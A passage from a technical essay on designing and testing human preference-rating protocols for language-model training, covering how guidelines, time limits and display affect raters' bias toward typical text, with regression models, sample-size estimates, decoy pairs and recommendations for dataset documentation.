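By analogy, a rater who knows that a model will learn from the label might choose the joke they think it should tell over the one that made them laugh. We can't infer from a bargaining game which joke that would be. Some raters might want the model to be inventive, and others might think a harmless pun is safer to teach. A dataset collected without any originality instruction could therefore already contain labels that reflect what raters wanted the model to learn instead of what they found funny.

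The participants' reasons are unclear. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool told WashU that people may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments in which participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. They rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more both immediately and later. The researchers take this as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation, but participants could also have rejected the offers deliberately because they cared more about fairness than about a few dollars.

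Participants in the 2024 experiments could return for another session, in which they learned that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up the changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit. Raters' choices may therefore not show what they really like, even after an instruction no longer applies.

### Telling obedience from taste

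A delayed test is still the natural first step. The developer would randomly give half the raters the originality guidelines and the other half the same guidelines without the parts on originality. Both groups would return one to two weeks later, the delay Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for a thorough retest, and choose between new pairs of equally good texts, with no mention of originality.

Suppose raters choose the police report type of joke 59% of the time without the instructions and 30% of the time with them in the original task. If the instructed group returns to 59% in the later test, the effect of the instructions didn't last. If the group stays at 30%, the whole effect lasted, and at 45% about half of it did. With 400 choices per group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 7 percentage points, or more if each rater supplies many of the choices. A sample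 of that size is large enough to detect the effect if half of it lasts, but not if only a small part does.

Each extreme has more than one possible explanation. A lasting effect could be a habit, as in the ultimatum game, so the later test should resemble the original job as little as possible. Raters who have learned to reject mugging puns can't rely on that habit when choosing between two story openings, especially if their only reward is reading the rest of the story. But if their taste has really changed, but only for jokes, the story test would miss the change.

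An effect that disappears doesn't prove that raters were only obeying the guideline either, because it may have drawn their attention to a merit in the gap year joke that they sincerely liked at the time and later stopped looking for. It could help if the developer told a third group to break ties by an arbitrary rule that is just as easy to apply, such as choosing the joke that mentions a person. If this group's labels shift as far as the originality group's, raters will apparently follow any rule. If the originality group's labels shift further, some raters probably recognised originality as a merit.

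The developer could also ask each rater which joke the guidelines favour and which one they like better. The gap between the answers would measure compliance directly and cheaply, but raters may adjust the second answer to match the first. Asking different raters the two questions avoids this, though it shows the gap only for the group.

Readers who never saw the guidelines can judge whether the instructed labels lead to writing that people want, which is a separate question from whether the raters' own tastes changed. Users might enjoy a model more even if its raters were only following instructions. They might also hate a model whose raters had sincerely come to love odd jokes.

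A fair test would train one model on each set of labels and have readers see perhaps 20 coffee jokes from each before choosing which model to keep. That would show them how often each model repeats the joke about the police report. Showing new readers the same pairs of jokes would favour the uninstructed labels, because those readers would be in the same position as the uninstructed raters and would share their leaning towards the familiar.

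## Designing and testing a collection protocol

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters to different guidelines, time limits or displays and then measured either α or the output diversity of a model trained on their labels. A search of the literature up to October 2026 found only studies that come close, which are most useful as templates for designing such an experiment.

### The nearest existing experiments

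Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest, in their randomised experiments on the vehicle game. In the smaller experiments, anyone who replaced an inattentive participant received that person's exact set of path pairs, so every condition covered the same pairs. The researchers also learned a separate reward function from each condition's labels. To compare conditions, they split the labels into equal training sets and counted how often the learned function led to near-optimal play, meaning a score more than 90% of the way from random play to the best possible.

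The labels and the learned rewards did not always change together. Training raters on regret did not carry over to a second game, yet the reward functions learned from those raters' labels led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's did. The groups were small, and the researchers judged this difference from graphs, without a significance test. The result is still a reason to check both the labels and the trained model when testing a protocol.

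Two other studies used language models as the raters. *AIR* (2025) compared six ways of collecting labels by training models on the labels and testing them on benchmarks. The same method did best with two labelling models, but the benchmarks did not measure variety. In *Style over Story* (2025), models chose story elements about character 29% less often when told to be creative than when given a basic instruction, and elements about setting 36% more often. Their choices about style barely changed. People may respond differently, since the same change to a labelling task moved human and model labels in opposite directions in the tweet experiments.

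### Eight groups of raters, one set of pairs

A direct test would cross two versions of each feature, which gives eight combinations, or cells:

| Feature | Version 0 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines (G) | Judge accuracy, clarity and fit to the request | The same, plus a definition of originality to use when the texts are otherwise about equal |
| Imposed time (T) | 20 seconds per pair after reading | 60 seconds per pair after reading |
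| Display (D) | One text at a time, scored from 1 to 7 | Both texts together, with a choice and a tie button |

The two times are only examples. In both time conditions, the answer buttons should unlock only for the last few seconds, because raters who could answer early would set their own pace. Raters who score one text at a time get half the time for each text.

Reiter and colleagues used a design of this kind for their language models, with the same 3,000 tweets in all 12 cells. They could test every model on every version, but a person who has read the originality guidelines can't forget them, so each human rater should work in only one randomly assigned cell.

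Every cell should use the same pairs of texts. If the more typical text in some pairs is also slightly better in a way that nobody measured, this will raise α in all eight cells, and most of the error will cancel when the developer compares them. Crossing the features also saves money. Each version of a feature is used for half of all judgments, so an experiment large enough to test one feature can test all three.

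The pairs should be close in quality. Before their experts compared research reports, Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors, disorganised citations or no coherent reasoning, and kept only the two best for each query. Their reason was that a model learns little from easy pairs, but the same filter would suit this test.

### The regression

For side-by-side choices, the developer can extend the regression that Zhang and colleagues fitted to HelpSteer. If A is always the text on the left,

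log [P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = λ + (α₀ + a_G G + a_T T + a_D D) ΔL + δ Δn + θ Δq

ΔL is A's average log-likelihood per token minus B's, Δn is the difference in length, and Δq is the difference in quality according to separate raters. G, T and D are 0 or 1, as in the table, and λ is the advantage of being on the left. The typicality weight is α₀ when all three features are at version 0, and a_G is the change that the originality guidelines make to it. Estimating a_D also requires the single ratings, converted into choices.

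Suppose α₀ is 0.57 and a_G is −0.285, so that the originality guidelines halve the typicality weight. If two texts have the same length and quality but one is 0.6 nats per token more typical, the more typical text wins 58% of the time under the plain guidelines and 54% under the originality guidelines. A four-point change is small but not implausible. Across Kern and colleagues' five layouts, the share of tweets that people gave each label had a standard deviation of about 3 points.

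G, T and D don't appear on their own because a guideline can't make raters prefer the text on the left. A fuller version of the regression should also include their interactions with Δn and Δq. More time may lead raters to give quality more weight, and if the better texts are also more typical, the short version would count part of that change as a change in α.

The quality weight θ also needs to be estimated, because a protocol has reduced the bias only if α falls relative to θ. Suppose α is 0.57 and θ is 1 in one group, while α is 0.285 and θ is 0.5 in another. Raters in both groups weigh typicality against quality in the same way, so the second group is no less biased, but its raters answer more randomly. Training could restore the full bias, because the tuned model depends on the reward divided by β, and a developer may well lower β if the model has barely improved.

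This makes the quality ratings important, but reliable ones are hard to get. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.241 for one person's preference ratings of text, where 1 is perfect. Moderate reliability took about three times as many ratings, and good reliability about nine times as many. If quality ratings behave similarly, controlling for quality with one rater would leave roughly three quarters of the error from unequal quality in α, and using nine raters would leave about a quarter. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three raters judging the same 14 prompts agreed well on which outputs were more creative (kappa 0.72), but they agreed on quality less often than expected by chance (−0.167), and the researchers used automatic measures instead.

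### Turning single ratings into choices

When raters score texts one at a time, their scores still imply preferences between the texts. If a rater gives A a 5 and B a 4, A wins. *DARC* (2026) counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and compares only scores from the same rater. In the regression, a tie can enter as two observations, one win for each text, each with half the usual weight.

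The same rater has to give both scores, so that they reflect the same standard. For a similar reason, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared scores only within a single screen of four critiques, where people's ratings are more consistent. Here, though, the rater must not see the two texts together, so texts for other prompts should come between them. The order should also be random, because *Same Words, Different Judgments* found a strong bias towards the more recent option when people saw options one after the other. For converted ratings, λ should therefore measure the advantage of coming second.

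Ties make the displays harder to compare. Suppose 100 people score two stories, 40 give both the same score, and the other 60 split 35 to 25 in favor of the more typical one. The typical story's share is 55% if each tie counts as half a win and 58% if the developer drops ties. When ties count as half wins, a seven-point scale could appear to lower α just by producing more ties than a side-by-side choice. The developer should fit the regression both ways and report how often each display produced a tie.

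Researchers who build training sets often distinguish small score gaps from large ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counts a one-point difference in HelpSteer2's overall scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) used a margin of 5 points and kept only texts on which all the raters agreed. A margin removes noise from training data, but it would also remove the close comparisons that this test depends on.

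### How many judgments

The published estimate gives a starting point. Zhang and colleagues report a standard error of 0.073 on 6,874 pairs, which implies a variance of 0.073² × 6,874, or about 36.6, per pair. For two independent groups with n judgments each, the standard error of the difference in α is √(2 × 36.6 / n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% level, d must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

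n = 2 × 36.6 × 2.8² / d²

| Fall in α from 0.57 | d | Judgments per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 0.285 | 7,100 | 14,200 |
| By a third | 0.19 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| By a quarter | 0.14 | 28,400 | 56,800 |

Detecting a fall by half therefore takes about 1,775 pairs, each judged once in each of the eight cells, or about 14,200 judgments in total. These are enough to test the separate effects of guidelines, time and display, but too few to show whether the features work together, for example whether the originality guidelines help only when raters have 60 seconds. The estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate for a single feature, so detecting an interaction as large as 0.285 takes four times as many judgments.

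The calculation assumes that choices are as noisy as HelpSteer's score differences and that typicality differences within pairs have about the same standard deviation as HelpSteer's, about 0.6 nats per token. Doubling that standard deviation would cut the requirement to roughly a quarter, but texts that differ so much in typicality are rarely equal in quality.

The estimate of 7,100 judgments per group also assumes that judgments from one rater are no more alike than judgments from different raters. If raters' values of α vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the required number rises to about 8,000 when each rater supplies 50 judgments, and to about 10,600 when each supplies 200. It is therefore better to hire many raters for short jobs than a few for long ones, even though training more people costs more.

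The requirement may also be too high. With HelpSteer's spread of typicality, 6,874 unrelated pairs would give a standard error of only about 0.04. The published standard error is larger, probably because it accounts for related pairs, such as several from one prompt. Using one pair per prompt might cut the number of judgments to about a third, but a developer should run a pilot before relying on that reduction.

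### What slower judgments cost

On a fixed budget, doubling the time per judgment halves the number of pairs and multiplies the standard error by √2, or about 1.4. With HelpSteer's figures, the number of pairs falls from 6,874 to 3,437 and the standard error rises from 0.073 to 0.103. If the developer halved the 7,100 judgments per group in a test, the chance of detecting a fall by half would drop from 80% to about 51%.

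The 64 annotators in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) took a median of 82.3 seconds to judge each piece of feedback on a story. At that speed, 14,200 judgments would take about 325 hours, or about 650 if annotators worked half as fast.

The trade-off looks different for a training dataset. The standard error of α is about 0.027 with 50,000 labels and about 0.038 with 25,000. Both are small next to a bias of 0.57, which extra labels don't remove. If slower judgments lowered α by even 0.1, they could be worth losing half the labels, though the reward model would also have less data for learning about quality. But nobody knows whether slower judgments lower α or raise it, so a developer should run the test before paying for them.

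Using both rating and comparison displays may make better use of the budget. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) identifies a simple setting in which collecting both ratings and comparisons gives more accurate scores than spending the same money on either alone. But accuracy there means recovering people's preferences, so a bias that both displays share would remain.

### Strange but poor decoys

A fall in α is not a success if raters have started to reward nonsense. To check for this, the developer can add pairs that match an ordinary, decent text with a strange, poor one. For example, the police report joke could be paired with "Coffee is a Tuesday that forgot its trousers". If raters choose the strange text more often under the originality guidelines than under the plain ones, the guidelines are leading them to reward strangeness.

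The simplest way to make decoys is to raise a model's temperature. Doing so spoiled the pairs that Nik Khah and Bahreini had hoped would be equally good, but decoys are meant to be poor. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) also found that the loss of quality at higher temperatures can quickly outweigh the gain in originality. It scores novelty as the harmonic mean of originality and quality, 2oq/(o + q), which is low whenever either is low. A text with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. A good decoy has high originality but a low novelty score, and separate raters should confirm that its quality is poor.

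The developer also needs the opposite trap, which pairs a familiar text that has a real fault with a less familiar one that doesn't, because otherwise a rater who always picked the familiar text would pass every check. Roy and colleagues built their image pairs this way and let raters record a tie when both images were about equally valid.

Adding 710 decoy judgments to the 14,200 would give 355 for each version of the guidelines. If decoys win 10% of the time under the plain guidelines, this sample would almost certainly detect a rise to 20%, but would detect a rise to 15% only about half the time. The developer should decide beforehand how large a rise would rule out a protocol.

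### A reward model for each condition

A single cell has too few labels to train a useful reward model. For comparison, *Creative Preference Optimization* used 42,058 preference pairs to tune models for creativity. A developer could first run the eight-cell test, then collect perhaps 40,000 labels under the current protocol and another 40,000 under the most promising alternative, using the same pairs for both.

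The developer can train a separate reward model on each set of labels, score new pairs of known quality with both, and, for each model, regress the difference in scores within each pair on ΔL, Δn and Δq. If the alternative protocol works, its reward model should give typicality less weight relative to quality than the other model does.

Next, researchers use each reward model to tune copies of the same language model, with the same β and number of training steps, and several random seeds. Everything except the reward model has to stay fixed because training can reduce variety by itself. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that standard methods of training on preferences often reduce it significantly. A drop in variety from the original model is therefore weak evidence about the labels, so researchers compare the tuned models with each other.

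Diversity needs more than one measure. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) used three, which compare the meanings of outputs, calculate an entropy-based score, and estimate whether outputs entail one another. Springer and colleagues calculated the entropy of the labels that their model judge gave to the stories:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of stories with a given label. With natural logarithms, exp(H) can be read as an effective number of labels. If a model spreads its coffee jokes evenly over ten ideas, that number is 10. If it uses the mugging pun 91% of the time and each of the other nine ideas 1% of the time, the number is about 1.6. Springer and colleagues repeated the check with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and the same model came out as more varied at every temperature.

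People should compare the outputs too. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), raters first judge the quality of each response, then compare two groups of three for overall variety, variety of style and variety of content. Separating style from content is useful because ten versions of the same pun in different formats would differ only in style. But raters are also told to choose the other group when one is too poor to judge, so some verdicts about variety are based on quality. A separate "too poor to judge" button would avoid this.

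### Protocol choices by task

Until someone runs such a test, developers have to choose based on weaker evidence. In the table below, "tested" means researchers used human raters of text to compare the choice with an alternative, though none of these tests measured α. "Inferred" means the support comes from a different kind of task or from indirect evidence, and "conjectured" means it comes from reasoning alone.

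| Task | Feature | Choice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Guidelines | Check for errors before giving a verdict | Tested: scores followed errors more closely, perhaps without random assignment |
| Factual answers | Time | No tight limit, and a question about the end of each answer | Inferred from raters' habit of skipping the ends |
| Factual answers | Display | Side by side | Tested on legal answers, but the rubric changed too |
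| Advice | Guidelines | Overall choice first, then usefulness and originality separately | Conjectured |
| Advice | Time | Rater's own pace, with times recorded | Conjectured |
| Advice | Display | Side by side, plus some single ratings | Inferred from work on combining the two |
| Fiction | Guidelines | Originality as a tie-breaker, defined with a list of clichés | Inferred from the effect of lists on a model judge |
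| Fiction | Time | Time to read everything and name each text's idea | Inferred from people giving titles to pictures |
| Fiction | Display | Side by side | Tested on GPT-2 and human stories |
| Fiction | Display | Sets of outputs, to judge repetition | Conjectured |

Originality has little place in guidelines for rating factual answers, where the main danger is that smooth phrasing hides an error. Developers should also be careful with majority votes, which can amplify a preference for typical text. Lv and colleagues, for example, kept the majority's choice for each pair. If each of three independent raters has a 59% chance of picking the more typical of two equally good answers, the majority picks it 63% of the time. Training on the individual votes avoids this amplification.

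Advice is harder to classify, since a recommendation is often common because it works. Separate questions about usefulness and originality would help, but it matters whether raters answer them before or after giving an overall verdict. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) had raters compare two speech samples and give an overall verdict, which the interface locked before showing six specific criteria, to keep the criteria from influencing that verdict. The study did not compare this order with the reverse. Putting the verdict first would be the wrong choice for factual answers, where the developer wants the error check to influence the verdict.

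*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a modest working example for fiction. Seven raters, chosen from 70 applicants, each compared 60 pairs of stories side by side, in random order, with definitions of the criteria at the top of the page. They made an overall choice and five specific ones for each pair, which gave 2,520 choices. The interface had no tie button, and a developer who borrows the design should add one. Written reasons were optional, and raters gave only 112, or about one for every four comparisons, so a developer who wants to know whether raters noticed a cliché will have to ask them directly.

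### What a dataset should document

Most public preference datasets leave out what an outsider would need to study these questions. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because more widely used datasets lack repeated items, varied wordings or records of time. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard datasets don't log response times, though recording them takes very little extra software. A dataset should include:

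- the guidelines word for word, with their examples and the date of every revision, as well as any training that raters received;
- a picture of the screen, the scale, the tie options, and the position and order of the texts in each judgment;
- any time limits, the time each judgment took (with reading separate from deciding if possible), and how the developer paid raters;
- an anonymous code for each rater and the condition that rater was in;
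- every individual label, including ties and skipped pairs, and not just the majority's choice;
- the model, prompt and settings behind each text, and the rules for filtering pairs;
- each text's length and log-likelihood, with the name of the base model that supplied it;
- some items that the same raters judged twice, and some with a different wording.

Repeating items costs money, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small subset would be informative. As a practical example, the report on the multilingual *Aya Model* (2024) describes the raters' schedule, the interface and the random order of the outputs. One person rated each example, and selected tasks had a second round of ratings, such as 100 examples in Spanish.

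Records of how annotators read would provide more information. De Langis and colleagues suggest using them to flag labels from people who read abnormally fast. If a developer excludes these labels, the dataset should still contain them, marked as excluded. Fast readers may favour typical text more than slow readers do, so excluding their labels could change α, and other researchers would need those labels to check whether it did.
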